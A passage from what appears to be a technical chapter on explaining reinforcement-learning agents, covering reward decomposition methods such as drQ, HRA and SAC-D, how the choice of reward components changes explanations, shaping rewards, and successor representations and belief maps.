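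For tasks too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues combined drQ with a deep Q-network and called the result drDQN. It trains each component's parameters $\theta_c$ on a batch of past moves, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_c) = \sum_i \left(r_{c,i} + \gamma\, Q_c(s'_i, a_i^+; \theta_c^-) - Q_c(s_i,a_i;\theta_c)\right)^2$$

$$a_i^+ = \arg\max_a \sum_c Q_c(s'_i,a;\theta_c^-)$$

As in an ordinary DQN, $\theta_c^-$ stands for the target network's parameters. If a move ends the run, the target is just the reward.

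The convergence theorem doesn't cover drDQN, which uses a network instead of a table. A network update can change the estimates for many states at once, rather than a single entry, so the greedy action may never settle. The network may also be unable to represent the correct values. Experiments are therefore needed to check whether drDQN's parts are accurate.

### A test against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues ran such an experiment in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to calculate every component value exactly. Its four reward components are cliffs, monsters, gold and treasure. Gold bars are worth 10 each, one treasure is worth 15 and another 1. Reaching a cliff, a monster or a treasure ends the run. The best route goes around a line of cliffs to the treasure worth 15.

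At intervals during training, the researchers used the known rules of the grid to calculate the true component values of each agent's current greedy policy, then measured the average gap between these and the learned values. The gap fell almost to zero for drDQN and the deep version of decomposed SARSA, and both agents found the best route. The gap stayed large for HRA, which failed the task.

This is good evidence that the drQ update works, but weak evidence about deep networks. The Cliffworld agents used a linear network for each component, and its input was all zeros except for a 1 marking the agent's position, so each network was in effect a table with separate parameters for each cell. The low error for SARSA is also a little surprising, because these agents kept choosing a tenth of their moves at random, and their values should have included the penalty for sometimes falling off cliffs.

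The HRA agent failed in the cell directly below the treasure, where the correct move is up. It instead moved right, into a wall, and stayed in that cell until the run timed out. Its component values predicted about the same treasure reward for every action, but they also predicted gold for each of the three actions that didn't end the run. HRA added the gold expected from the best plan for gold alone, which was to go and collect it among the cliffs, to the treasure expected from the best plan for treasure alone, which was to step up and take it on the next move.

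The discount factor and rewards made this mistake almost unavoidable. The discount factor was 0.99, so bumping into the wall reduced the treasure's value by only 1%, while a gold bar collected ten moves later would add about 9 points. The agent never went to get the gold because, by the same calculation, the wall was again the better choice on the next step.

The phantom gold was a false prediction, but it was the real reason the agent hit the wall, because the agent chose whichever action had the highest sum. A developer looking for the bug could learn a lot from those bars, but they would mislead a user who wanted to know what the agent was about to do.

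### Crashing to save fuel

The same researchers trained all three methods on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which the agent fires a main engine, a left engine, a right engine or none. The agent receives a reward of 100 for landing safely and −100 for crashing. It also receives penalties for using fuel and several shaping rewards, such as for staying upright and moving slowly. This time the networks had a hidden layer of 64 units, so they weren't equivalent to lookup tables.

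drDQN and decomposed SARSA learned to land consistently. HRA got worse as training went on. Its lander either flew up out of the frame or tipped over and fell. Shortly before one crash, the reward difference explanation showed that the agent preferred firing no engine to firing the main engine because this avoided penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that HRA was ending the run early to escape the penalties, as a result of optimizing each component separately.

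The two-prize error probably accounts for much of this. The fuel component's value is highest if the lander never fires an engine again, while the landing component's value is highest if it fires whatever engines it needs. Adding these two best-case values credits the agent with a safe landing that uses no fuel, and doing nothing at the current step looks compatible with both futures.

No one calculated exact component values for Lunar Lander, so the good landings show only that the total values drDQN and SARSA learned were good enough to act on.

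A simpler check did turn up a problem. Components that contain only penalties can't have values above zero, yet HRA gave some of them, including the velocity penalty, very large positive values. The researchers traced this to Adam, a widely used algorithm that adjusts each parameter's step size during training. Early in training, Adam can push some of these estimates slightly above zero. Later targets then include the positive estimates, so the error can grow. HRA's update may make this worse because it always picks the action with the highest estimate for that component, and that estimate is the most likely to have a positive error.

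An ordinary Q-value would have hidden this error. It mixes rewards with penalties, so a positive number wouldn't have looked suspicious.

The problem isn't unique to HRA. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a lander with an actor-critic method and found that its crash value drifted back and forth across zero once it had learned to land. They capped the target at zero:

$$\text{target}_{\text{crash}} = \min\left(0,\; r_{\text{crash}} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{crash}}(s',a')\right)$$

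They also added a term to the loss that penalized positive estimates. Together, these changes kept the crash predictions negative, although the agent didn't learn to land any better. The fault was most pronounced when they cut the store of past moves from 1,000,000 to 20,000, and they used the smaller store for the demonstration. A sign check takes little effort and is worth running, but it misses errors in size, so a crash value of −3 passes even if the true value is −30.

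### Penalties that only exploration would bring

Decomposed SARSA avoids HRA's error because it uses the same next action for every component. Its values are correct for the policy that the agent follows in training, including exploration. Developers usually turn exploration off after training, so the values may reflect mistakes that the agent no longer makes.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) found a clear case of this in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. They built a strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four quadrants of the map each turn, gaining points for damaging enemies and losing points for damaging friends. The agent learned with decomposed SARSA over 30,000 games, while its exploration rate fell from 0.9 to 0.1. After training, it appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other option. Yet its values for damage to friends were often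 strongly negative even for attacks on enemies.

A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that friends occupy half the quadrants and that hitting one costs 10 points. An agent that moves at random one turn in ten will hit a friend on 5% of its turns, for an average loss of 0.5 points a turn. At the game's discount factor of 0.9, these losses over all later turns add up to

$$-0.5 \times (0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = -0.5 \times 9 = -4.5$$

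The explanation for every attack on an enemy would therefore show a bar of −4.5 for damage to friends, although the correct value is 0 once exploration stops.

Comparing two actions removes some of this error. If two attacks carry the same −4.5, it cancels in the reward difference explanation. But it doesn't cancel if one of the attacks will get the agent destroyed, because a destroyed agent has no later turns in which to hit a friend by accident. The attack that ends the run then looks better. Anderson and colleagues called this pattern "paranoia" and described it as the agent expecting undeserved penalties for staying alive too long.

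Of the 124 people in their study, 8 noticed the problem, and all 8 had seen bars showing the component values. The bars clearly helped, but most people who saw them didn't mention the problem. Noticing it also wasn't enough to diagnose it. One participant suggested that the agent was worried about meeting a map with four friendly forts, but the researchers found the real cause by examining how SARSA learns.

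Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an explanation needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejected as well as the one it chose, and that the agent can only learn the rejected actions' values by trying actions it thinks are worse. Reducing exploration is therefore not much of a solution. With drQ, the agent can explore as much as it needs and still learn the values of the greedy policy. If a deployed agent will keep exploring, though, SARSA's values are more accurate.

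### Checks in other deep agents

drQ is still a standard example of the approach. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, uses it to introduce reward decomposition. Researchers haven't always followed its advice on learning the parts, however.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained the agents for two user studies with HRA, updating each head on its own. They describe the resulting values as faithful to the agent's decision-making. This is true in that the agent acts on their sum, but the values can still be wrong as predictions. One of their agents drove on a simulated highway and earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. Under HRA, the right-lane bar shows the reward the car could expect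 if it drove only to earn right-lane points from then on, but this car drove mostly for speed.

Septon and colleagues compared the total reward of a multi-headed highway agent with that of an ordinary one and found the two in the same range. This shows that splitting the reward didn't harm the driving, but it doesn't test whether any one bar in the explanation was right.

MacGlashan and colleagues checked the learned components more directly. Their method, SAC-D, adds reward decomposition to soft actor-critic, an algorithm whose actor samples each action from a learned distribution. SAC-D avoids HRA's error because all the components use the same next action, sampled from the actor's current policy. For a trained lander, the researchers compared each component's prediction with the discounted reward that followed. The predictions generally matched well, except for the landing bonus.

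Near the end of each run, the predicted landing bonus leveled off while the true value kept rising. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown. The agent's input stays the same during that wait, so it doesn't show whether the bonus is one step away or twenty. The researchers therefore added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving.

To measure the effect, they trained two new models, one with the extra input and one without, to predict the landing reward from 2,000 recorded runs. They tested both on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings.

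| Inputs | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with actual reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.61 | 0.521 |
| With time since stopping | 1.05 | 0.996 |

An error of 5.61 is small compared with a landing bonus of 100, but the low correlation shows that the original model did not capture how the value changed over time. These figures come from models trained directly on recorded outcomes, which is an easier task than learning from the agent's changing estimates. They show that the missing input was an obstacle, but they don't measure how accurate the agent's component values became.

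Soft actor-critic keeps two networks that estimate the Q-value and uses the lower estimate, to counteract a tendency to overestimate. SAC-D, which splits the Q-value into components, finds the network with the lower total and uses all of its component values. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately can produce a total that neither network predicted. Suppose one network gives component values of 5 and −2, for a total of 3, and the other gives 4 and 0, for a total of 4. The separate minimums are 4 and −2, for a total of 2. This is HRA's mistake with a minimum in place of a maximum. The version of SAC-D that took separate minimums performed clearly worse than ordinary soft actor-critic across eight simulated tasks.

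SAC-D also has a mild form of SARSA's problem. Its component values describe an actor that samples actions from its distribution, but the agent always took the average action in the evaluation runs.

The worst component errors appeared in Ant, where the agent controls a four-legged robot. SAC-D did much worse there than the ordinary algorithm. Ant runs rarely end in failure, so the stored past moves included few failures, and the networks predicted them badly. When a run does end in failure, every component's future reward drops to zero, so each prediction can be far off. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the ordinary algorithm suffered less because the errors partly canceled in the total, with an overestimated reward for forward progress offsetting an overestimated cost of movement. When they changed the task so that runs never ended in failure, the errors shrank and the two algorithms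 performed much more similarly. Reducing the influence of conflicting components during training also restored performance in the original task, but in a speed test on a two-legged walking task, this adjustment slowed training from 142 steps per second to 26.

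## Who chooses the parts, and does the choice change the explanation?

The hospital robot's chart had bars for punctuality and battery use because its designer had defined those components. Another designer could have divided the same reward differently, which would have changed the explanation but not the robot's behavior.

### One reward, many splits

Take any two components and any function $h(s,a)$. Adding $h$ to one component and subtracting it from the other leaves the total reward unchanged:

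$$R'_1 = R_1 + h \qquad R'_2 = R_2 - h$$

The Q-values and the best policy therefore stay the same too. But the two entries in the reward difference explanation (RDX) move in opposite directions:

$$\Delta'_1 = \Delta_1 + \Delta_h \qquad \Delta'_2 = \Delta_2 - \Delta_h$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is the difference between the two actions' values when $h$ is the only reward. Since $h$ can be any function, one bar can have any length, as long as another bar offsets it.

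Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, point out that any task's reward can be split in infinitely many valid ways, and give two useless examples. One gives every component an equal share of the reward, so all the bars have the same length. The other gives the whole reward to one component and nothing to the rest.

Sensible ways of splitting the reward can also produce different explanations. The robot's lobby route beat the service corridor by 5 on punctuality, 3 on battery use and 1 on wheel wear, and lost by 5.5 on blocking people's way and 0.5 on collisions. The table shows how the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) changes with the choice of components.

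| Components | Reasons for the lobby | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | Punctuality +5, battery +3 | Blocking people −5.5 |
| Punctuality split by cargo | Battery +3, medicines on time +2, meals on time +2 | Blocking people −5.5 |
| Punctuality, blocking and collisions merged into "service" | Battery +3 | Service −1 |

In the second row, the designer divides the 5 points for punctuality into 2 for medicines, 2 for meals and 1 for linen. The lobby's total disadvantage is still 6, and the three largest gains now add up to 7. Battery use moves to the top of the list, although punctuality as a whole still contributes more. In the third row, service comes to 5 − 5.5 − 0.5 = −1, so punctuality, which was the biggest reason for choosing the lobby, becomes part of a reason against it. The battery saving alone outweighs this disadvantage.

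All three explanations correctly describe the same robot making the same choice. Merging parts is riskier when it combines gains with losses, because it hides a trade-off the user may care about. Finer splits keep the trade-off visible, but each part is smaller and so less likely to appear in the short list.

The robot's behavior can't show which split of the reward is right, because drQ with a table of values learns the same total under every split. A punctuality bar therefore shows only that the designer gave the agent a separate reward with that name, not that the agent has any concept of punctuality.

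### Why shaping dominated Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues divided Lunar Lander's shaping reward into four components, for angle, leg contact, distance from the pad and speed. They were surprised that these components almost entirely determined the choices of the drDQN and decomposed SARSA agents. In one state near the pad, the MSX for firing the main engine instead of doing nothing consisted mainly of speed and distance, although they had expected avoiding a crash to matter most. They saw the same pattern at other decision points, and warned that developers ultimately want the agent to pursue the real reward.

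Some shaping rewards should never appear in an RDX at all. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) describes a form that Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The *potential* $\Phi$ is a score for how promising a state is. Ng and colleagues proved that any policy that is optimal with this shaping is also optimal without it. The reason is visible when the shaping rewards are added up over a run of $T$ moves:

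$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first move contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so these terms cancel, as do the terms for every later state except the last. If the final potential is zero, the shaping component's value is $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every action. An RDX compares two actions from the same starting state, so its shaping bar is zero. Splitting the shaping into several parts doesn't change this, as long as each part has its own potential that ends at zero.

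The requirement that the final state have zero potential is easy to miss. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each move cancels the potential added by the previous one, but no move follows the last one to cancel what it added. The agent's actions affect which final state it reaches, so, as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes, the leftover term can change which policy is best. When a network learns the potential, developers have to set the final value to zero themselves, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some may prefer not to, and *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers giving up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same in exchange for faster learning.

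Lunar Lander's shaping reward doesn't meet either requirement. It is the plain change in a score, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, with no $\gamma$. Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* documentation defines a run's total reward as the plain sum of its step rewards, and for that undiscounted total the missing $\gamma$ makes no difference. But Juozapaitis and colleagues trained their agents with $\gamma = 0.99$, and the discounted sum is

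$$-\Phi(s_0) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\Phi(s_t) + \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_T)$$

The middle term rewards the agent for spending time in states with a high score. If two landings each take 101 moves and end in the same state, but the 100 states in between all score −10 in one landing and −50 in the other, their shaping values differ by 40 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 25 points. That is a lot next to a landing bonus of 100. The last term doesn't vanish either, because a lander resting upright on the pad has a much better score than one hitting the ground at speed.

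The shaping bars may therefore be right, since shaping changes what this agent is trying to maximize. But they probably dominate partly because of how an RDX compares actions. It changes a single action, which lasts a fraction of a second, and assumes that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A competent lander will usually land safely in both cases, so the crash and landing bars are close to zero and small differences in speed and distance remain. This would happen even if the crash penalty were the main reason the agent had learned to land gently.

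Estimation error is also possible. Retraining with the missing $\gamma$ and a final potential of zero would help check for it, because the correct shaping bars would then be zero and any nonzero bars would be errors.

### Parts chosen by people

Designers choose most components. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026), for instance, values a footballer's action as a weighted sum of tactical features that the action should bring about. Attackers can have features that depend on their own actions, but all defenders share the same team-level features at each moment, so these rewards can't distinguish a good defender from a poor one on the same team.

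Designers often change the reward when they divide it. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024), Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues trained agents to set data rates for virtual-reality and cloud-gaming users on a simulated 5G network. Earlier work had rewarded agents with a single quality index from 1 to 5, based on delay and the share of data packets that arrived. The new reward has separate components for delay, packet delivery and data rate. In the simulations, packet delivery contributed most to good performance, which is useful for an engineer to know. But the earlier index had no term for data rate, so the new components explain agents whose goal is somewhat different from that of the earlier agents.

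Each component in this system is also the lowest score among the network's users, so a low packet-delivery bar shows that someone's connection is expected to be bad, but not whose. The researchers also added a shaping term to each component instead of giving shaping its own bar. Shaping of the right form would still cancel when actions are compared, but any other shaping would distort bars with names like "delay", where a reader wouldn't think to look for it.

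Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, went further and designed rewards for the sake of explanation. They observe that most robot tasks give a single reward for success, which can't be split into parts. They therefore rewarded a simulated robot arm separately for the shape and color of the objects it picked up, and a simulated flying robot for landing on surfaces that were flat and not gray. Each action was a complete grasp or landing at a chosen point, because a small movement could begin many different plans.

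The arm chose the best available object in 90.93% of its picks, compared with 87.64% for ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward. As with the highway agents, this comparison doesn't test the individual bars.

In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube over a red one. The blue cube's values were 0.557 for color and 0.516 for shape, and the red cube's were 0.017 and 0.745. The explanation was that the arm chose the blue cube for its higher color value despite its lower shape value, which is odd because both objects were cubes. The shape value predicts future reward for picking up cubes and can differ between two identical shapes, so a user who reads it as a description of the object will misunderstand it.

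The researchers also passed these numbers to ChatGPT, which answered questions about the choice in plain language. Their example prompt gives the shape difference between the chosen cube and another blue cube as −0.09, but it should be +0.09 according to the listed values. Adding up the differences would have revealed the mistake, because with the wrong sign the chosen cube would be worse on both color and shape and couldn't have had the higher total.

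The new reward also changes the goal slightly. The color reward ranges from 0 for red to 1 for purple, and the shape reward is 1 for a cube and 0 for a bowl. Taken literally, these rules give a purple bowl the same immediate reward as a red cube, although the task was to pick up cubes. A single reward for picking the right object would avoid this problem, but it would have no separate parts to use in an explanation.

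### Parts learned from the total

Grimm and Singh tried to find a good split automatically. Their network divides the reward in each state into shares, and training favors parts that an agent can collect separately. Let $U_i^{\pi_j}$ be the amount of reward $i$ that an agent collects when it follows the best policy for reward $j$. In its basic form, the method maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_i U_i^{\pi_i}(s) - \sum_{i \ne j} U_i^{\pi_j}(s)\right]$$

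The first sum is high when each part is worth pursuing. The second is high when pursuing one part also earns another, so the method subtracts the second sum from the first.

When the agent stands between two prizes worth 1 each, making each prize its own part gives $J = 2$, because each part earns 1 under its own policy and 0 under the other's. If each part instead gets half of each prize, both sums are 1, so $J = 0$. If one part gets both prizes, $J$ is at most 1, because the empty part contributes nothing.

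Grimm and Singh tested the method on a five-by-five grid with a reward in each corner. With four parts, the method could assign each corner its own part. With three, it combined the two top corners, and with two, it divided the grid into halves. A person still chooses the number of parts, and here that choice determined whether an explanation could distinguish between the corners.

Training was also unstable. One run put all four corners into a single part, and another put three of them together. The researchers reduced the problem by giving more weight to parts in danger of becoming empty. For each experiment, they kept the highest-scoring of four runs. In three Atari games, nearly all of each reward went to a single part, and the parts mostly corresponded to regions of the screen, which a person would still have to look at and name.

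This method also can't recover a bonus and a penalty that arrive on the same move, because every share is positive. A reward of +3 can be split into +2 and +1, but never into +5 and −2. This limits the method's explanations, since users often want to see such conflicts.

*Causal state distillation*, the method that filters the state separately for each component, can also learn the components from the total reward. Lu and colleagues train one reward predictor for each filtered view and require the predictions to add up to the observed reward. One predictor could meet this requirement by predicting the whole reward while the others output zero, so the method also encourages each view to carry information about its own reward and little about the others.

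In Gopher, where hitting the gopher earns 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15, the researchers identified the gopher component by inspecting the results after training. They also measured how often the filtered views led to the same action as the full state. Training the views to be small and separate raised this agreement from about 80% to 85% in Gopher but cut it from 88% to 66% in Ms. Pac-Man. Rewards in Ms. Pac-Man depend on one another, since Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill, and the researchers report that this dependence made the reward predictions less accurate. Forcing the parts to look separate may therefore remove information that the agent needs.

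### Outcomes that the value must pass through

An explanation doesn't have to use parts of the reward. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, have a user list meaningful outcomes, such as damage to a base or time spent in a safe position. The agent learns a *general value function* for each outcome, which works like a Q-value but adds up that outcome instead of reward. A second network, $C$, then calculates the Q-value from these predictions alone:

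$$Q(s,a) = C\big(x_1(s,a), \dots, x_n(s,a)\big)$$

Here $x_i(s,a)$ is the predicted future total of outcome $i$ under the agent's greedy policy. The agent's choice must depend on these predictions, because the state can affect the Q-value only through them. A predictor trained separately from the agent might not affect the choice at all. In simulated runs, the prediction errors were small by the end of training.

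When $C$ is a weighted sum, each outcome's contribution is its weight times the difference between the two actions. Other combinations need a rule for sharing the credit. Lin and colleagues use *integrated gradients*, which moves in a straight line from the rejected action's predictions $x^b$ to the chosen action's predictions $x^a$ and averages the effect of each outcome along the way:

$$\text{credit}_i = (x_i^a - x_i^b)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial C}{\partial x_i}\big(x^b + \alpha(x^a - x^b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

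The credits always add up to the difference in Q-values, so the researchers can draw them as bars and apply the MSX as before.

Suppose a delivery robot's value is the number of parcels it delivers times the fraction that arrive undamaged. One route delivers 2 parcels with half undamaged, for a value of 1. The other delivers 4 with three-quarters undamaged, for a value of 3. Along the straight line between the two routes, the undamaged fraction averages 0.625 and the number of parcels averages 3. The extra parcels are therefore credited with 2 × 0.625 = 1.25 points, and the better handling with 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. These add up to the difference of 2.

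Other rules reach the same total. Changing the number of parcels first and the handling second gives 1 point to each outcome. The reverse order gives the parcels 1.5 points and the handling 0.5. Integrated gradients treats the outcomes evenly, but its split is still partly a convention, even though the user has fixed the outcomes and the agent has fixed $C$.

Lin and colleagues' method works even when the reward has no parts. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 point for every step until the run ends. One agent correctly pushed left when the cart was near the right edge, but it also pushed left in the mirror-image state, near the left edge. The explanation gave most of the credit to the pole's angle, and the researchers concluded that the agent hadn't learned how dangerous the left edge was.

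They also built a strategy game called Tug of War, in which the only reward is for winning or losing. The agent used 17 outcomes, covering damage to each base by each type of unit and the ways a game can end, and won nearly every game against its training opponent. It later lost to a new opponent after barely defending its lower base. The explanation showed that the agent expected to gain more from attacking in the upper lane. Further analysis suggested that it had never lost to that kind of attack during training.

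Somebody still has to choose the outcomes. An agent whose only outcome is the reward could learn well and explain nothing. More detail also has a drawback, since an agent with 131 outcomes learned less steadily than the one with 17. Lin and colleagues argue that the effort is worthwhile where people need explanations, and that many applications already have suitable measurements.

### Parts written by a language model

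In TalkToAgent, the system for questioning an agent that controls water tanks, a language model chooses the reward components instead of a human designer. Kim and colleagues give GPT-4.1 a description of the tanks, and it names each component and writes the code to split the reward. If the code fails, another copy of the model suggests a fix and the first tries again.

The tank reward was an easy case:

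$$r = -\left[100\,e_1^2 + 100\,e_2^2 + \lVert \Delta u \rVert^2\right]$$

The errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the distances of two water levels from their targets, and $\Delta u$ is the change in the pump settings. The formula is already a sum of three terms with clear meanings, so a reward with many conditions and products would be a harder test.

The system sent 97.5% of 90 sample questions to the right explanation tool. Kim and colleagues also tested how reliably it wrote alternative control policies and found that the debugging step greatly reduced failures. Neither result measures how often the system splits a reward correctly. Another model call checks generated code against the user's request, but its instructions are about control policies. The paper describes no test of whether the new components add up to the original reward.

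A developer could easily test a model's split of a reward function by running the old and new functions on the same recorded moves and comparing the totals. This would catch a missing term or a wrong sign. It wouldn't show whether the split was helpful, because every valid split passes, including one that combines punctuality and blocking people's way into a single part. Newer models probably make fewer coding errors, but they still have to choose how to split the reward.

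### Rewards that resist splitting

A single reward for winning has no parts to separate. A designer can divide wins by how they happen, such as which enemy base falls, but this describes how the game ends more than why the agent made a move. Outcome predictions like those of Lin and colleagues are more informative, but someone has to choose which outcomes to predict. Lu and colleagues expect learned factors to be hard to interpret when there is only one kind of reward.

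Some rewards depend on several conditions being met together, so they aren't a sum of separate rewards for each condition. For example, a robot might earn 10 points only when a parcel arrives both on time and undamaged, and nothing for meeting just one condition. Assigning 5 points to each condition would be arbitrary, but if the 10 points are treated as one component, the explanation won't show which condition the robot predicts will fail.

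Rewards learned from human preferences are difficult for another reason. Developers show people pairs of results, ask which is better, and train a *reward model* to predict the answers. A common version assumes that the probability of preferring result A to result B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Only the total reward $R$ appears in this formula, so two splits with the same total predict the same answers. No number of comparisons can show that a person cared twice as much about accuracy as about politeness. Developers can instead ask people to rate each quality separately, much as rubric rewards for language models score separate criteria. The developers must then choose weights for the ratings, and the weighted sum may not match the choices people make when they judge a result as a whole.

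## What does the agent expect to happen, and when?

A component value shows what kind of reward an agent expects, but not which events will produce it. A taxi with a high Q-value might be driving straight to its passenger or going to refuel first. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proposed explaining a choice by its intended outcome, meaning the later states and actions that the agent's learned values are based on. They first proved that this outcome can't always be recovered from a trained agent's Q-values.

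### Two routes with the same Q-values

The proof concerns tasks with more than one optimal policy, and its example is a small chain with two actions and rewards of 2 and 1. To illustrate the difficulty with a similar chain, suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a row and finishes in cell 4. A step moves it one cell and earns 1, a jump moves it two cells and earns 2, and rewards are not discounted.

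| Cell | Q-value of a step | Q-value of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | not possible |

One robot steps from cell 1 to cell 2 and then jumps to the end, so it never enters cell 3. Another steps through every cell to the end. Both robots have these Q-values, so the table doesn't show whether a robot that has just left cell 1 will pass through cell 3.

Yau and colleagues conclude that developers have to collect the missing information while the agent is training, but their proof doesn't quite require that. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper read the proof as a single counterexample, which shows that recovering the route is sometimes impossible, not always. The proof also assumes that we have only the Q-values. Anyone who knows how the robot breaks ties and has a simulator of the row can put the robot in cell 2 and see which way it goes. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024)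 note more generally, in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the policy and a perfect model of the environment are enough to compute the exact distribution of future events.

An agent's expectations depend on its model of the environment as much as on its policy. A table of Q-values doesn't record where each action leads, even if the task has only one best policy.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) had already built explanations by simulating the agent. The method runs the agent's policy in a model of the environment, which the developer either has or trains separately, and translates the simulated states into descriptions such as "next to a forest". If a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the method raises the Q-values of the moves the user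 suggested, simulates the resulting policy, and reports how its consequences differ from those of the original policy. Kim and colleagues drew on this approach when they split their water-tank agent's values over time.

When the environment is random, van der Waa and colleagues' method can follow the most likely transition at each step. This gives the user a single readable path, but one that may be unlikely to occur. If each of ten moves independently has a 10% chance of being delayed, the most likely path has no delays, but it occurs only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

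### Predicting things other than reward

*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) introduced general value functions, which Lin and colleagues later used to predict outcomes such as damage to a base. Defining one requires choosing a policy to follow, a signal to add up, a rule for when to stop, and a final value to add at that point. For example, a function that predicts how many more moves a game will last uses a signal of 1 on every move and a final value of 0.

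Sutton and colleagues wanted a robot to learn many such facts at once from its sensors. General value functions are useful for explanation mainly because each one has a correct answer. Someone can follow the stated policy, add up the signal and compare the total with the prediction.

Now let the signal be 1 whenever the agent is in some state $s'$, and 0 otherwise. The general value function is then the state's occupancy frequency, the expected discounted number of visits that Khan and colleagues used in their explanations:

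$$M^{\pi}(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s') \,\middle|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true. The full set of these predictions is called the *successor representation*, which Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced to help agents generalize between states that lead to similar futures. If each state has a fixed reward $R(s')$, multiplying visits by rewards gives the Q-value:

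$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^{\pi}(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

The visits depend on the policy but not on the reward, so a developer can change the rewards and immediately recompute the current policy's Q-values, much as they can after changing the component weights in MacGlashan and colleagues' work.

These numbers can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities. In a maze example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning*, the number for a neighboring cell is 5.97 when the agent moves at random, because it keeps wandering back, and 1.0 when it follows the best policy. As with Q-values, a low number can mean either a late visit or an unlikely one.

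The formula needs a separate entry for every state, and *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that this has restricted the method to small, discrete tasks. To avoid this, researchers usually have a network learn a short list of features for each state and predict their discounted sums instead, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) does. This works for choosing actions but is less helpful for explaining them, because a learned feature may not correspond to anything a person could name.

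### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' *belief map* is a successor representation for pairs of states and actions. For each action $a$ in state $s$, the map $H(s,a)$ lists the discounted number of times the agent will later take each action in each state. Saulières counts 16 works that explain an action through the states it is expected to lead to, and 10 that use expected reward. Belief maps are distinctive because the agent learns them together with its Q-values, from the same moves.

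After each move, the agent updates its Q-value as usual and then updates the map:

$$H_{\text{new}}(s,a) = H_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,\mathbb{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H_{\text{old}}(s',a^*) - H_{\text{old}}(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{s,a}$ is a map with a 1 for the state-action pair just visited and 0 everywhere else, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The update has the same form as Q-learning, with this map in place of the reward.

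Take the delivery robot in its three-cell corridor, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The finished map for moving right from cell 1 has three entries that aren't zero:

| Move | Discounted visits | Reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |

The products add up to 0.81, which is the robot's Q-value for this move. Yau and colleagues proved that this match holds throughout training, and not just at the end, if the Q-values and the maps all start at zero:

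$$\sum_{s',a'} H(s,a)[s',a']\,R(s',a') = Q(s,a)$$

To see why the starting values matter, let $D(s,a)$ be the gap between the two sides. Suppose each pair always earns the same reward. Subtracting one update from the other cancels the reward and leaves

$$D_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\eta)\,D_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\gamma\, D_{\text{old}}(s',a^*)$$

If every gap starts at zero, no update can create one. Developers sometimes start Q-values high to encourage exploration, which makes the gaps start high too. With $\gamma$ below 1, these gaps shrink toward zero as the agent keeps updating every entry, but a map from early in training won't account for the Q-values the agent is using.

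The match checks only one entry of each map, because only one move in the corridor earns a reward. The products would still add up to 0.81 if the map for moving right from cell 1 also had a 0.5 for turning left into the stairwell. The update rule makes the other entries reasonable, but the identity can't confirm them. A half-trained map also matches half-trained Q-values perfectly, however poor both are.

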